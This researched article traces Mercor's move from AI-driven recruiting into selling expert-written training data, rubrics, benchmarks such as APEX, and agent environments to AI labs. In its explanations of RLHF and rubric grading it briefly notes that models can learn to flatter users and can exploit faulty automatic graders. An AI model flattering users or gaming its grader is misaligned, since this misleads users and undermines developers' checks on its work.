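# How Mercor went from AI recruiting to supplying training data for frontier AI labs

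## Mercor as a hiring service, 2023 to early 2024

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other specialists to produce material that AI developers use to train and test their models. Investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026, according to its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Its first business, in 2023, was finding software engineers in India and hiring them out to start-ups in the United States.

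### The founders and the first placements

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023, when they were 19 and in their second year of university. Foody and Midha attended Georgetown, and Hiremath attended Harvard. They knew each other from their high school debate team in San Jose, California. Hiremath and Midha were the first pair to win all three national policy debate tournaments. Foody had been starting small businesses since childhood. During the pandemic he launched one that helped start-ups work with Amazon's cloud servers, and Hiremath joined him. At Mercor, Foody became chief executive, Hiremath chief technology officer and Midha chief operating officer.

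Much of what is known about Mercor's first months comes from its founders and investors, and their accounts differ in small ways. All of them trace the idea to a hackathon in São Paulo, Brazil. *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) places all three founders there, while Contrary Research mentions only Foody. According to Quinn, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile published by the Mercor investor Felicis, the hackathon lasted three weeks, and the founders knew that many talented engineers at the Indian Institutes of Technology struggled to find jobs even though American technology companies wanted their skills. The first customers were friends. Quinn describes them as friends at Harvard with projects to staff, while The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes them as friends with their own start-ups.

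At first, the founders matched Indian developers with American start-ups by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets from their dorm rooms, Contrary Research reports. Their first client agreed to pay $500 a week for a developer. By Roytburg's account, Mercor passed on roughly 70% of that, or about $350, to the developer and kept the rest as a service fee.

For that fee, Mercor found the client a candidate and handled the logistics of hiring abroad. The fee does not seem to have changed much in the first year. Contrary Research cites a figure of about 35% for February 2024. It calls this a mark-up, which would be a percentage of the worker's pay, but compares it with gross margins, which are a percentage of the client's bill. On a $500 bill, Mercor would keep about $130 if the figure is a mark-up and $175 if it is a share of the bill. The original $150 fee is between the two.

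### The AI interviewer

While Mercor recruited manually through WhatsApp, it could grow only as fast as its staff could read résumés and talk to people. According to Contrary Research, the founders concluded in mid-2023 that this process would not scale and built an AI interviewer, at first as an internal tool. Foody, however, told the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that the company began by automating how it reviewed résumés, conducted interviews and decided whom to hire (Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). The two accounts differ by a few months at most.

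Mercor launched publicly in January 2024, and *Introducing Mercor* (Foody, 2024) described how the service worked. An applicant submitted a résumé, and Mercor's software collected whatever else it could find about them, such as personal portfolio pages and code on GitHub (a site where programmers store and publish code). The AI interviewer then spoke with the applicant in real time on a video call, asking questions based on their background, including past employers and personal projects. The interview took about 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research, and the software asked follow-up questions to gauge particular skills.

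A company looking to hire described the person it wanted in ordinary English. Foody's example was a full-time Python developer with experience in computer vision. The search compared the request with résumés, websites, Twitter accounts, GitHub pages and transcripts of the AI interviews, matching by meaning as well as keyword, and returned the closest matches within seconds. The company could immediately watch the recorded interviews, add a candidate to its team with one click and manage payments through Mercor.

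The transcripts matter most for Mercor's later business. Each interview left a recording and a text that the next client's search could find, whereas a human recruiter usually keeps only a few notes about one job. In the later version of the product that Contrary Research describes, applicants who pass an assessment do not have to repeat it for similar roles, so the cost of vetting them can be spread over several placements.

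Foody has given several reasons for automating this process. In the launch post he wrote that employers traditionally scrutinize only their final applicants closely, and that software could do this for everyone at the start. Mercor (2024) presented the same idea as a matter of fairness in a September press release, in which Foody said that every applicant deserves an interview. He told Cowen that people and jobs are poorly matched because a job seeker applies to a couple of dozen jobs, a company considers a tiny fraction of the people who could do the work, and a LinkedIn profile reveals little about whether someone will perform well. This last problem is probably worst for an engineer in India whose college and past employers are unfamiliar to a start-up founder in California.

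Mercor also made the stronger claim that its software could predict how well a person would do the job. Pulse 2.0's *Mercor* repeated this claim in reporting on the company's 2024 funding. General Catalyst, Mercor's first major investor, went further in *Our Investment in Mercor* (2025), writing that Mercor was already outperforming human recruiters. General Catalyst owned part of the company and offered no figures. A proper test would compare both the software's scores and recruiters' forecasts for the same people with how those people performed on the job. Even that test would cover only people who were hired, since the job performance of rejected applicants can't be observed.

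Foody was more careful when he spoke with Cowen. He thought that models working from recorded interviews would eventually beat human interviewers, "because humans aren't very good at it", but he expected a lot of noise from things like illness and family trouble, and thought really good prediction was perhaps ten years away. He also said that a person's present ability is easier to measure than how they will develop over six months in a job. He admitted that some applicants had cheated successfully in Mercor's interviews with AI tools that suggest answers on screen, though he said the company had since become good at catching them. On this evidence, the AI interviewer of 2023 is best understood as a cheap first screen, and it is much less clear whether it could pick the best engineer out of ten good ones.

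### First revenue and the seed round

The business grew for most of a year without outside investors. By Roytburg's account, it reached a revenue run rate of $1 million within nine months. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year, so Mercor would have been taking in over $80,000 a month by then. In his launch post, Foody described it as seven figures of "annual recurring revenue". That term comes from subscription software and makes a staffing business's revenue sound a little steadier than it is, since the revenue recurs only while the client keeps the engineer.

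The company was also making a profit, which *Feeding the machine* calls modest. *weekly startup spotlight*, a newsletter by harsehaj, puts it at $80,000, but that figure is secondhand and best treated as approximate.

Neither Foody nor Roytburg specifies whether the first million dollars was everything Mercor's customers spent or only Mercor's 30% share. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, calls the full amount, before contractors receive their share, "gross revenue." If the first client's $500 a week was a typical price, a million dollars in gross revenue would represent about 38 engineers working all year, and Mercor's share would be $300,000. If the million was Mercor's share alone, it would represent about 128 engineers.

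Either way, very few engineers were at work compared with the number of people who had signed up. Foody reported a talent pool of 100,000 users in 25 countries and "thousands of interviews", so most users had probably registered without being interviewed. Still, by the end of its first year Mercor had interviewed far more people than its start-up clients were likely to hire.

Foody told Cowen that the founders initially had trouble finding $10,000 of working capital. In January 2024, Foody announced that the company had raised $3.6 million in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that dates its investment to 2023, led the round. The other investors were Scott Sandell, the head of the venture firm NEA, Soma Capital, Link Ventures and 2 | Twelve Angels.

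By then the founders had largely left university. Foody told Roytburg that he did not turn up for his final exams in the spring of 2023, and Hiremath took a leave of absence, according to Quinn. Contrary Research reports that all three left for good after winning Thiel Fellowships in March 2024. The investor Peter Thiel's foundation grants these fellowships to young people who build something instead of studying.

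The launch post is entirely about hiring. Foody wrote that Mercor aimed to become "labor's matchmaker", and he did not mention training data or AI labs as customers.

### Data labelling before 2024

Meanwhile, a separate industry, data labelling, was looking for people. Machine-learning systems find patterns in large collections of examples, which people usually have to produce, sort or mark first. Early labelling was simple and badly paid. Thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, earned pennies for marking pictures as dogs or cats. When companies began to develop self-driving cars, workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones in street scenes.

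Chatbots changed what the workers had to do. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training that relies on two kinds of human work. In one, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

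In RLHF, a model produces two or more answers to a question, and a person chooses the best one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, so it can score new answers without anyone reading them. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score well. Because the second model does the scoring, a limited number of human ratings can guide a much larger amount of training.

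The training depends on the quality of those ratings. Almost anyone can tell a dog from a cat, but, as *Feeding the machine* points out, judging whether medical advice is good takes medical training. The second model can also learn the wrong thing. If raters tend to like flattery, the chatbot may learn to flatter users, which is easier than learning to check facts. AI developers later tried to fix these problems with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria written by experts, and with simulated software in which models practise whole tasks.

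Two companies sold most of this work. Scale AI, founded in 2016, grew by labelling data for self-driving cars and organized hundreds of thousands of workers around the world. In 2023 it launched Outlier, a platform that pays people by the hour to label data, draft test prompts and grade a model's answers for accuracy and grammar, according to Nieman Lab. Edwin Chen founded its rival, Surge AI, in 2020. He had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter, where he disliked the error-filled data he received from vendors, whom he called "body shops". Surge recruited more selectively than Scale and paid better, around $30 an hour. In 2024 it reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion, compared with $870 million for Scale.

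Programming was one of the first subjects that required specialists instead of ordinary labellers. In January 2023, the month Mercor started, Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) reported that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 40% of them were programmers who wrote material to teach models software engineering. One South American developer told Semafor that he had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem, and then solve it. When he found a bug, he had to explain what was wrong and how to correct it, rather than just fix it. He had taken an unpaid five-hour coding test to be considered for the work, and had not heard back when he spoke to Semafor.

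To get data from hundreds of programmers who can also explain themselves in English, a company must first find them, check that they are competent, sign contracts with them across several countries and arrange to pay them. Mercor had built software for most of these tasks to place engineers one at a time, and it had a large pool of applicants for whom its start-up clients had no work.

Mercor's recruiting business was an imperfect fit for training data. Semafor noted that the contractors OpenAI and others hired typically lacked advanced coding knowledge, so a company selling basic coding data did not need Mercor's best candidates. A good interview for an engineering job also does not show that someone will write careful explanations for a model, hour after hour. But Turing, an older agency that also used AI to vet programmers, had already moved from staffing into training data after OpenAI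 approached it in 2022. Scale AI approached Mercor in early 2024, asking for 1,200 software engineers.

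## The first work for AI companies, August 2023 to early 2025

### The meeting with xAI

The founders had already been in contact with an AI developer before Scale's order. In August 2023, when Mercor was seven months old, a customer introduced them over Zoom to the co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. Foody said in Lenny's Podcast's *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history* (2025) that he had told xAI Mercor's Indian engineers were very good at mathematics and coding because, unlike American students, they did not have to study history and English as well. Two days later, Mercor's founders met all of xAI's founding team except Musk at a Tesla office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

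xAI did not become a customer at that point. It was still pre-training its model, the stage before post-training, and it had no use yet for people to write and grade answers.

The founders say the meeting changed their view of the market anyway. Hiremath told Quinn that they realized "almost immediately" that AI developers needed a way to assess the people who produced their data. But Mercor's launch post in January 2024, four months after it raised its seed round, still offered only a hiring service. Quinn reports that the founders spent months after the meeting working on a version of the product that could hire more people faster, though this would have helped start-up clients too. The meeting probably did suggest to them where demand might come from, but it is harder to know how clearly they saw this in 2023, since they were describing it two or three years later.

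### The order from Scale AI

In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for software engineers because Scale's customers now wanted to teach chatbots to code. *Feeding the machine* puts the request at 1,200 engineers. Quinn puts it at more than 1,000, as does Foody, who on the podcast referred to Scale only as "one of the crowdsourcing players". The request was far larger than anything Mercor had handled. Mercor's first-year revenue would have paid for at most 128 full-time engineers.

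Mercor had hardly any staff. Conrad reported in *Mercor's AI Interviewed 300,000 Job Seekers, Now Valued at $250 Million*, a September 2024 Forbes article, that the company ran entirely on contractors from its own platform until February 2024. Foody told Quinn that going through a company that already worked with the labs had seemed more efficient than approaching them directly.

Foody said that Mercor then received a flood of support tickets from engineers who had not been paid, and Quinn adds that the engineers also found the platform badly managed. Scale seems to have been responsible for paying them. Foody said that Mercor had "referred" the engineers to the job, a looser arrangement than its usual one, in which the client paid Mercor and Mercor paid the engineer.

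The revenue figures fit that reading. At the $500 a week that Mercor's first client paid, 1,200 engineers would have brought in about $31 million a year. Yet Foody recalled that Mercor's run rate was only $1.5 million when he was talking to Benchmark, the venture capital firm that led its next funding round in September 2024. Even if all of that had come from Scale's order, it would be about $24 a week per engineer. Mercor may have earned a small referral fee, the engineers may have done little work, or the job may already have been over. In each case, Mercor probably gained more from what the order showed it about the market than from the income.

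This story comes mainly from the founders. Foody told it on the podcast, *Feeding the machine* relates it from his point of view, and Quinn wrote his profile for Felicis, which has a stake in Mercor. By the time Foody was telling it publicly in 2025, Mercor and Scale were competing for the same customers. Neither he nor Quinn says how many engineers missed their pay, how much Scale owed them or whether they eventually received the money.

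Scale has answered a different criticism from Foody, that it had lost its focus on product and quality. In Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*, it said its data quality was at a record high and added: "There must be something Brendan admires about Scale if he keeps mentioning us". That does not settle what happened to the engineers in 2024. The complaints are believable, because *Feeding the machine* describes Scale's reputation among data workers for chaotic management and a California lawsuit accusing it of wage theft. Surge also faces a suit in California over unpaid wages.

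Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, was another recruiter that data suppliers turned to when they ran short of specialists. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, told The Verge that established suppliers came to him in 2024 asking for experts. Early in 2025 he started selling to the AI labs himself.

Foody said Mercor dropped the intermediary to treat the experts with dignity and pay them well, and to "cut out the middlemen". The second reason would have been enough on its own, because Scale made its money from the difference between what the labs paid it and what it paid for the work. A recruiter that sold directly to the labs could keep some of that difference and pass some on to the workers.

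### Selling to AI companies directly

Foody says Mercor began working directly with the labs in May 2024. Quinn gives no month, but writes that within a couple of months of deciding to bypass Scale, Mercor was working with Cognition and "a leading frontier lab", which he does not name. Cognition is a start-up that makes Devin, an AI agent for software engineering. It is not usually counted among the frontier labs, but it suited Mercor well as an early customer because most of the people registered with Mercor were engineers.

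According to Foody, Mercor had nobody in sales or marketing for its first year and a half of this work, and new business came by word of mouth. He advised other founders to look for the customer who is "surprisingly easy to sell into", and admitted that he had once spent a lot of time trying to force demand. The start-ups that hired Mercor's first engineers had presumably been harder to sell to. At first he thought the timing was right for Mercor because language models could now read résumés and hold interviews. He later decided the reason was a new group of buyers with a great deal of money and an urgent need.

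Two of Mercor's early employees had already worked in the data business. Sid Potdar, its second employee in the United States, had been head of growth at Scale. Foody said that Potdar joined while Mercor was still running on its seed funding. If Conrad is right that the company had no employees of its own before February 2024, Potdar arrived between then and September. Mercor took Scale's order and then bypassed Scale in the same period, but it is unclear whether he joined before or after that. Mercor also hired OpenAI's former head of human data operations. People from those jobs would have known what the labs were buying and what they disliked about their suppliers. Three founders in their early twenties could not easily have learned this from placing engineers.

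The first lab project that Foody remembers well was an urgent request for mathematicians. Mercor found 25 Olympiad medallists in 24 hours for labs that wanted their models to surpass people at competition mathematics, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), a summary of an interview with him. The AI interviews and the searchable database presumably helped with such jobs, but Foody acknowledged to Conrad that Mercor also searched LinkedIn for people to fill particular roles.

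Orders also stopped abruptly. TBPN Digest's *Mercor's 21-year-old founder* (2025) gives the example of a lab that needs a surge of mathematicians for one training run and then winds the work down. Hourly contractors from an outside firm suit such work better than permanent employees.

In January 2024 Mercor had 100,000 users and had held "thousands" of interviews. By September, Conrad reports, it had assessed 300,000 people and held more than 100,000 interviews. The pool of people had roughly tripled while the number of interviews had grown at least tenfold, as one would expect if Mercor had begun to find work for people who had previously only signed up. More specialized jobs could require a second, more detailed interview with the AI.

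The work had also spread beyond programming. Foody told Conrad that several leading labs he could not name had used Mercor to find professional writers and videographers to create data. In its funding announcement that month, Mercor listed law, chemistry and finance among the fields in which its customers hired. It still worked for other employers, and Foody mentioned consulting, engineering, finance and law firms as clients.

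### OpenAI and the unnamed labs

For some time, Foody did not publicly name the labs. In February 2025, five months after the Forbes article, he discussed a new funding round on television and said that Mercor's clients included top AI labs, but declined to confirm which ones, according to CNBC's *AI hiring startup Mercor now valued at $2 billion*. TechCrunch named OpenAI as a customer the same month. In March, Foody said that Mercor worked with all five of the top American labs, again without naming them.

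An OpenAI spokesperson's remarks in June 2025 partly support Foody's account of what the labs wanted. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), the spokesperson said that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, having concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. OpenAI had been looking for suppliers of more specialized data. It therefore reached that conclusion between the middle and end of 2024, when Mercor was growing fastest. But the statement that OpenAI increasingly relied on Mercor came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who gave no starting date.

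Later sources identify the customers more directly but don't make it any clearer when they signed up. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, TechCrunch, October 2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information) reported that by July 2026 Mercor was telling potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

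OpenAI may have been the "leading frontier lab" of mid-2024, but its links to Mercor don't prove it. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, both sat on OpenAI's board when they invested in Mercor's September 2024 round. However, board members make private investments for their own reasons and do not usually choose a company's data suppliers. The hire from OpenAI's human data team could also have brought knowledge of OpenAI without bringing a contract.

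In a transcript of the Lenny's Podcast episode, Foody says early on that "we met OpenAI" and then saw the market changing, but when he tells the full story later in the episode, the company is xAI. The first mention may be a transcription error, so it isn't reliable evidence of which lab came first. OpenAI was very probably a customer by early 2025. It could have been the first frontier lab to hire through Mercor, but so could another of the five.

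### When the business changed

Foody's claims about growth give a way to date the change without relying on his story about Scale. In March 2025 he said that annualized revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months. In September 2025 he said it had grown from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months. Counting back from either date gives April 2024, just before May, when he says the first direct work with labs began.

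A 500-fold increase in revenue over 17 months is average growth of about 44% a month. The March figures give an average of 52% a month over the shorter period, but growth was uneven. Foody said he promised Benchmark a run rate of $50 million by the end of 2024 and reached it to within two weeks, which would mean growth of over 60% a month from April to December. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* also estimates $50 million for the end of that year.

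| Date | Annualized run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By autumn 2023 | $1 million | Roytburg |
| Start of 2024 | $1 million | Sacra (estimate) |
| About May 2024 (inferred from the growth rate) | $1.5 million | Lenny's Podcast |
| End of 2024 | $50 million | Lenny's Podcast; Sacra (estimate) |
| February 2025 | above $75 million | CNBC |
| March 2025 | $100 million | TBPN Digest |

These figures agree well, but most come from Foody, and Sacra's estimates may draw on the company's statements. They show that he has been consistent, but they are no substitute for independently checked accounts.

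The top of the table shows that Mercor had reached $1 million in annualized revenue by the autumn of 2023 and was still at about $1 million in April 2024, when Foody's count begins. Allowing for rounding, the original hiring business seems to have stopped growing for roughly half a year before the work for AI companies took off. Starting the count in April 2024 also makes the growth rate look higher. If Foody had started in October 2023, when Mercor first reached $1 million, the climb to $500 million would have taken 23 months, at a still extremely fast rate of about 31% a month.

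Other accounts put the change later. Contrary Research places the move from recruiting into AI training in 2024 to 2025. In November 2026, Foody wrote that Mercor had spent "the last two years" building the means to train and evaluate frontier models, which would put the start in late 2024. These dates fit a start in spring 2024 if they refer to the period when Mercor expanded beyond supplying people and built a larger service around the work.

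Mercor's revenue shifted quickly from hiring to work for AI companies. If the old hiring business stayed near $1 million, it made up about 2% of the run rate by the end of 2024. It may have grown, since Mercor still had consulting, finance and law firms as clients that September, but even at ten times its former size it would have been a fifth of the total. Foody told CNBC in February 2025 that the jobs most in demand were in software engineering, medicine, law and banking.

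## What the AI labs bought and how the business grew, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, AI companies mostly hired experts from Mercor by the hour. Over the next year and a half, the experts spent more of their time writing tasks that software could grade and less time judging a model's answers one by one.

### From ratings to rubrics

Contrary Research describes four kinds of work that Mercor's experts did for the labs. For RLHF, a physician might rank several diagnoses of the same patient. A lawyer might write a complete legal analysis for a model to imitate. Others wrote rubrics or helped build reinforcement learning environments, simulated software in which models practise. Surge's founder Edwin Chen told The Verge that the labs kept buying the older kinds of work as they added newer ones.

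Models such as OpenAI's o1 had improved quickly at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This requires a clear sign of success. Running code shows whether it works, but no comparable test exists for a legal brief. To train models on such work in the same way, AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics, which list point by point what a good piece of work contains.

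*Feeding the machine* gives an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. A user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics said that refining one rubric often takes ten hours or more, and people in the industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

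The labs could not get this knowledge from the internet. A published merger agreement does not show how the bankers checked the accounts or handled inconsistent figures, and banks and law firms have little reason to share their internal work. Zeff reported that the labs instead used Mercor to hire people who had worked at such firms. This carries a legal risk. Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from their former workplaces, but acknowledged that "there are things that happen".

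Suppliers told The Verge that demand was highest in fields where the work is valuable and the results are fairly easy to check. Software engineering came first, followed by finance and consulting. Law was also in demand, although its results were harder to check.

### One task, from brief to training signal

Zhou Yixiao (2026), in a Chinese-language profile of Mercor on Sina, describes an advertisement offering bilingual legal experts $70 to $80 an hour. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. They had to complete two AI interviews and a paid trial before starting about two months of work translating, rewriting and checking Chinese legal material.

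To illustrate the later steps, suppose a lab notices that its model keeps missing problems in one type of contract and asks for tasks that target this weakness. A lawyer writes the request to the model, attaches a contract and lists ten things that a good review must contain, such as a warning that the limit on liability does not cover data breaches. On some Mercor projects, the lawyer does this in a program called RL Studio, where a second expert approves the task, returns it for changes or discards it.

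The lab's model then attempts the task many times, and another model checks each attempt against the lawyer's rubric. If the ten criteria count equally, an attempt that meets eight of them scores 0.8 and one that meets four scores 0.4. Training makes the model more likely to write reviews like the higher-scoring one. The same rubric can grade thousands of attempts without further work from the lawyer. Other lawyers can also read and correct the rubric, which they can't do with the scoring model in RLHF.

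The automatic grader is a weak point, however, because a model that trains against a faulty grader can learn to exploit its mistakes. Mercor told Time that AI and human grading agreed 89% of the time in its own benchmark, according to Zhou. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of the AI developer Cohere, raised a more basic objection, telling The Verge that reinforcement learning works towards a single measure of success and copes badly when several values conflict. For example, a client may want a contract review to be both thorough and short, but a checklist has to fix the balance in advance.

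### APEX and Deeptune

In October 2025 Mercor published its own benchmark, the AI Productivity Index (APEX). About 100 experts helped develop its 200 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each task would take a professional one to eight hours and had a rubric with an average of 29 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest at the time, with 64.2%.

APEX-Agents followed in January 2026. It placed models in simulated offices with files and software, where they had to produce work fit to send to a client. Every model Mercor tested completed less than a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the benchmarks still show how far Mercor's work had moved from supplying engineers. In March 2026, Mercor released APEX-SWE with Cognition, its early customer. To make one debugging task, Zhou reports, an engineer wrote 500 to 1,000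 lines of normal system logs, hid 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of the fault among them, and prepared chat messages, monitoring tools and a reference fix.

A task like this can be adapted to train models as well as test them. Benchmarks can also bring in business. Scale's head of research described a strategy of selling AI developers evaluations that reveal their models' weaknesses, then selling them data to fix those weaknesses. Mercor also sold training data, so it had the same incentive.

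Mercor also bought companies that built environments. In February, the law firm Orrick, which advised on the deal, announced in *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) that Mercor had bought Sepal, a maker of training data, benchmarks and environments. In July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a New York start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to the sales software Salesforce. Its chief executive compares these copies to flight simulators, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). A model can make mistakes in the copies without damaging a real company's records.

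*Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) divides an environment into the software where the work happens, the tasks, and the "verifiers" that check whether the model succeeded. Mercor's experts already wrote the tasks and verifiers, and Mercor was already buying software from Deeptune.

Foody had personally invested in Deeptune a few months earlier. In his announcement, he said he had invested because he admired its founder. He told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that a future acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation". Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, raised the possible conflict of interest, since Foody was on both sides of the sale. Mercor did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether he made money on the sale.

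Mercor continued to supply people by the hour. In early 2026, Contrary Research listed hourly billing as Mercor's main source of revenue. Mercor (2026) wrote in June that many customers used their own platforms instead of Mercor's. For those customers, Mercor still mainly found and managed people, even if those people were now writing rubrics.

### What Mercor kept

Contrary Research put the average pay of Mercor's experts at $85 an hour in October 2025. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The rest of what clients pay covers direct costs, mostly contractors' pay.

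Suppose average expert pay stayed at $85 an hour and Mercor had no other direct costs. At the 2025 margin of 27%, that $85 would be the other 73% of the bill, so the client would pay about $116 an hour and Mercor would keep $31. At the 2026 margin of 33%, the client would pay about $127 and Mercor would keep $42. Mercor's mark-up on the expert's pay would be 37% in 2025 and 49% in 2026.

The 35% figure that Contrary Research gave for February 2024 was probably a mark-up, because a 35% mark-up is the same as a 26% margin, which is very close to the margin in 2025. Mercor's share of the bill had hardly changed from about 30% in 2023. Its growth came from billing for far more hours at much higher rates.

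If a rubric takes ten hours of work, it would cost a lab about $1,160 at the 2025 price, and 10,000 rubrics would cost $11.6 million.

### Meta's investment in Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta now owned nearly half of a company that supplied rival labs, and a data supplier learns a good deal about what its customers are trying to teach their models. OpenAI and Google wound down their work with Scale, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Handshake's chief executive said demand for his company's data tripled overnight.

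Mercor's run rate doubled between the end of 2024 and March 2025, when it reached $100 million. That is growth of about 26% a month. It then grew about 29% a month, to over $450 million by 10 September. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that customers leaving Scale might explain part of this later rise. The Meta deal probably helped Mercor keep up its pace as it became larger, but it did not start the growth. By September, Scale was working with OpenAI and Google again, at least to some extent.

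### Run rates and revenue

Later that September, Mercor reached $500 million. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the same figure. In October, investors put in $350 million at a $10 billion valuation.

| Date | Annualized run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $100 million | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | $500 million | The Next Web |
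| March 2026 | $1 billion | Lazarus, from Foody |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | Lazarus |

It is unclear when Mercor's run rate reached $1 billion. Foody said in July 2026 that it had doubled from $1 billion in four months, which suggests March, but Lazarus also writes that Mercor reached $1 billion "last year". Both could be true if revenue barely grew in the first quarter of 2026. Foody also said the rise from $1 million to $2 billion took 24 months, but his earlier claims put the starting point in April 2024, which would make it 26 months.

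All these figures include the money Mercor passes on to contractors. Mercor defended this as common accounting practice, which Surge and Scale also follow, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*.

Mercor's actual revenue was much lower than its run rates. The Information, which saw the company's financial documents, reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, "up 70% from all of last year". That implies about $361 million for all of 2025. 茄子 describes the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would mean that Mercor earned $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone. That can't be right for a company with a run rate of $100 million that March, so this report follows The Information's wording.

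A run rate of $2 billion means Mercor took in about $167 million in June, more than a quarter of its revenue for the half-year. Zhou reports that Mercor said in May it was paying contractors over $14 million a week. At a 33% margin, that corresponds to a run rate of about $1.1 billion. Unless the May figure was out of date, much of the increase came in the few weeks before the end of June. Because the labs can stop ordering abruptly, revenue from one very good month is a poor guide to revenue over the next year.

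### Other recruiters that made the same change

Mercor's founders say they foresaw this market after meeting xAI in 2023. But several other recruiters moved into training data around the same time.

| Company | Earlier business | Move into training data | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Vetted software developers | After OpenAI approached it in 2022 | About $300 million, early 2025 |
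| Mercor | Vetted software engineers | After Scale approached it in early 2024 | $2 billion, June 2026 |
| Handshake | Job site for students and graduates | Early 2025, after data suppliers asked it for experts | Nearly $1 billion, 2026 |
| micro1 | Vetted software engineers | By 2025 | $100 million, December 2025 |

The figure for Turing covers the whole company, while The Information counts only AI training in its figure for Handshake. Contrary Research says micro1 passed $100 million in December 2025, though Reuters had reported that amount in July. Turing started selling training data about two years before Mercor, and Turing, Handshake and Mercor all did so after a buyer came to them. Invisible Technologies, which began with a personal assistant bot that passed tasks to workers overseas, also ended up selling training data.

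Industry demand therefore explains Mercor's change of business better than its founders' foresight does. The founders deserve more credit for selling directly to the labs early and moving quickly from engineers to other professions, which may be why Mercor outgrew Turing and micro1. Both of those companies also used AI to vet engineers, so the AI interviewer alone doesn't explain Mercor's growth. Handshake, which started a year later, reached nearly $1 billion largely because it already had millions of graduates on its site.

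### Scale's lawsuit

Scale attributed some of Mercor's success to alleged misconduct by Eugene Ling, a former Scale manager who had joined Mercor. On 3 September 2025 it sued Ling and Mercor in federal court in San Francisco. Scale alleged that Ling had copied more than 100 confidential documents to his personal Google Drive, many of them about one large customer, and that he had contacted this customer for Mercor while still working for Scale. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling Mercor "a small and new competitor", although Mercor's revenue run rate was already about half of Scale's 2024 revenue.

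Surya Midha replied that Mercor had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in its trade secrets. He said Ling had told Mercor about old files on his drive, and that the company had never opened them and had offered to have him destroy them. Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) lists only the original filing. It is unclear whether the suit is still open, and Scale's allegations remain unproven.

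### A few large customers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, roughly $559 million compared with $55 million from all other customers. Mercor's customers included the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, but it still depended on a few buyers. Foody has compared this dependence to that of the chip designer Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers.

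Appen, an Australian data-labelling company, earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell 97% from over $4.3 billion in 2020 as customers left and training methods changed. Mercor faces a similar risk, since its customers buy from several suppliers and could easily move their spending, as they did when they left Scale.

### The March 2026 data breach

In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor and many other companies used. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told affected experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and had downloaded personal data. The Next Web reported that hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes, including interview recordings and identity documents. Plaintiffs in a California class action put the number of people exposed at more than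 40,000.

Mercor wrote in June that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. The two accounts can be reconciled, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. But it is more than the number of contractors active on the platform in a typical week, which was about 30,000.

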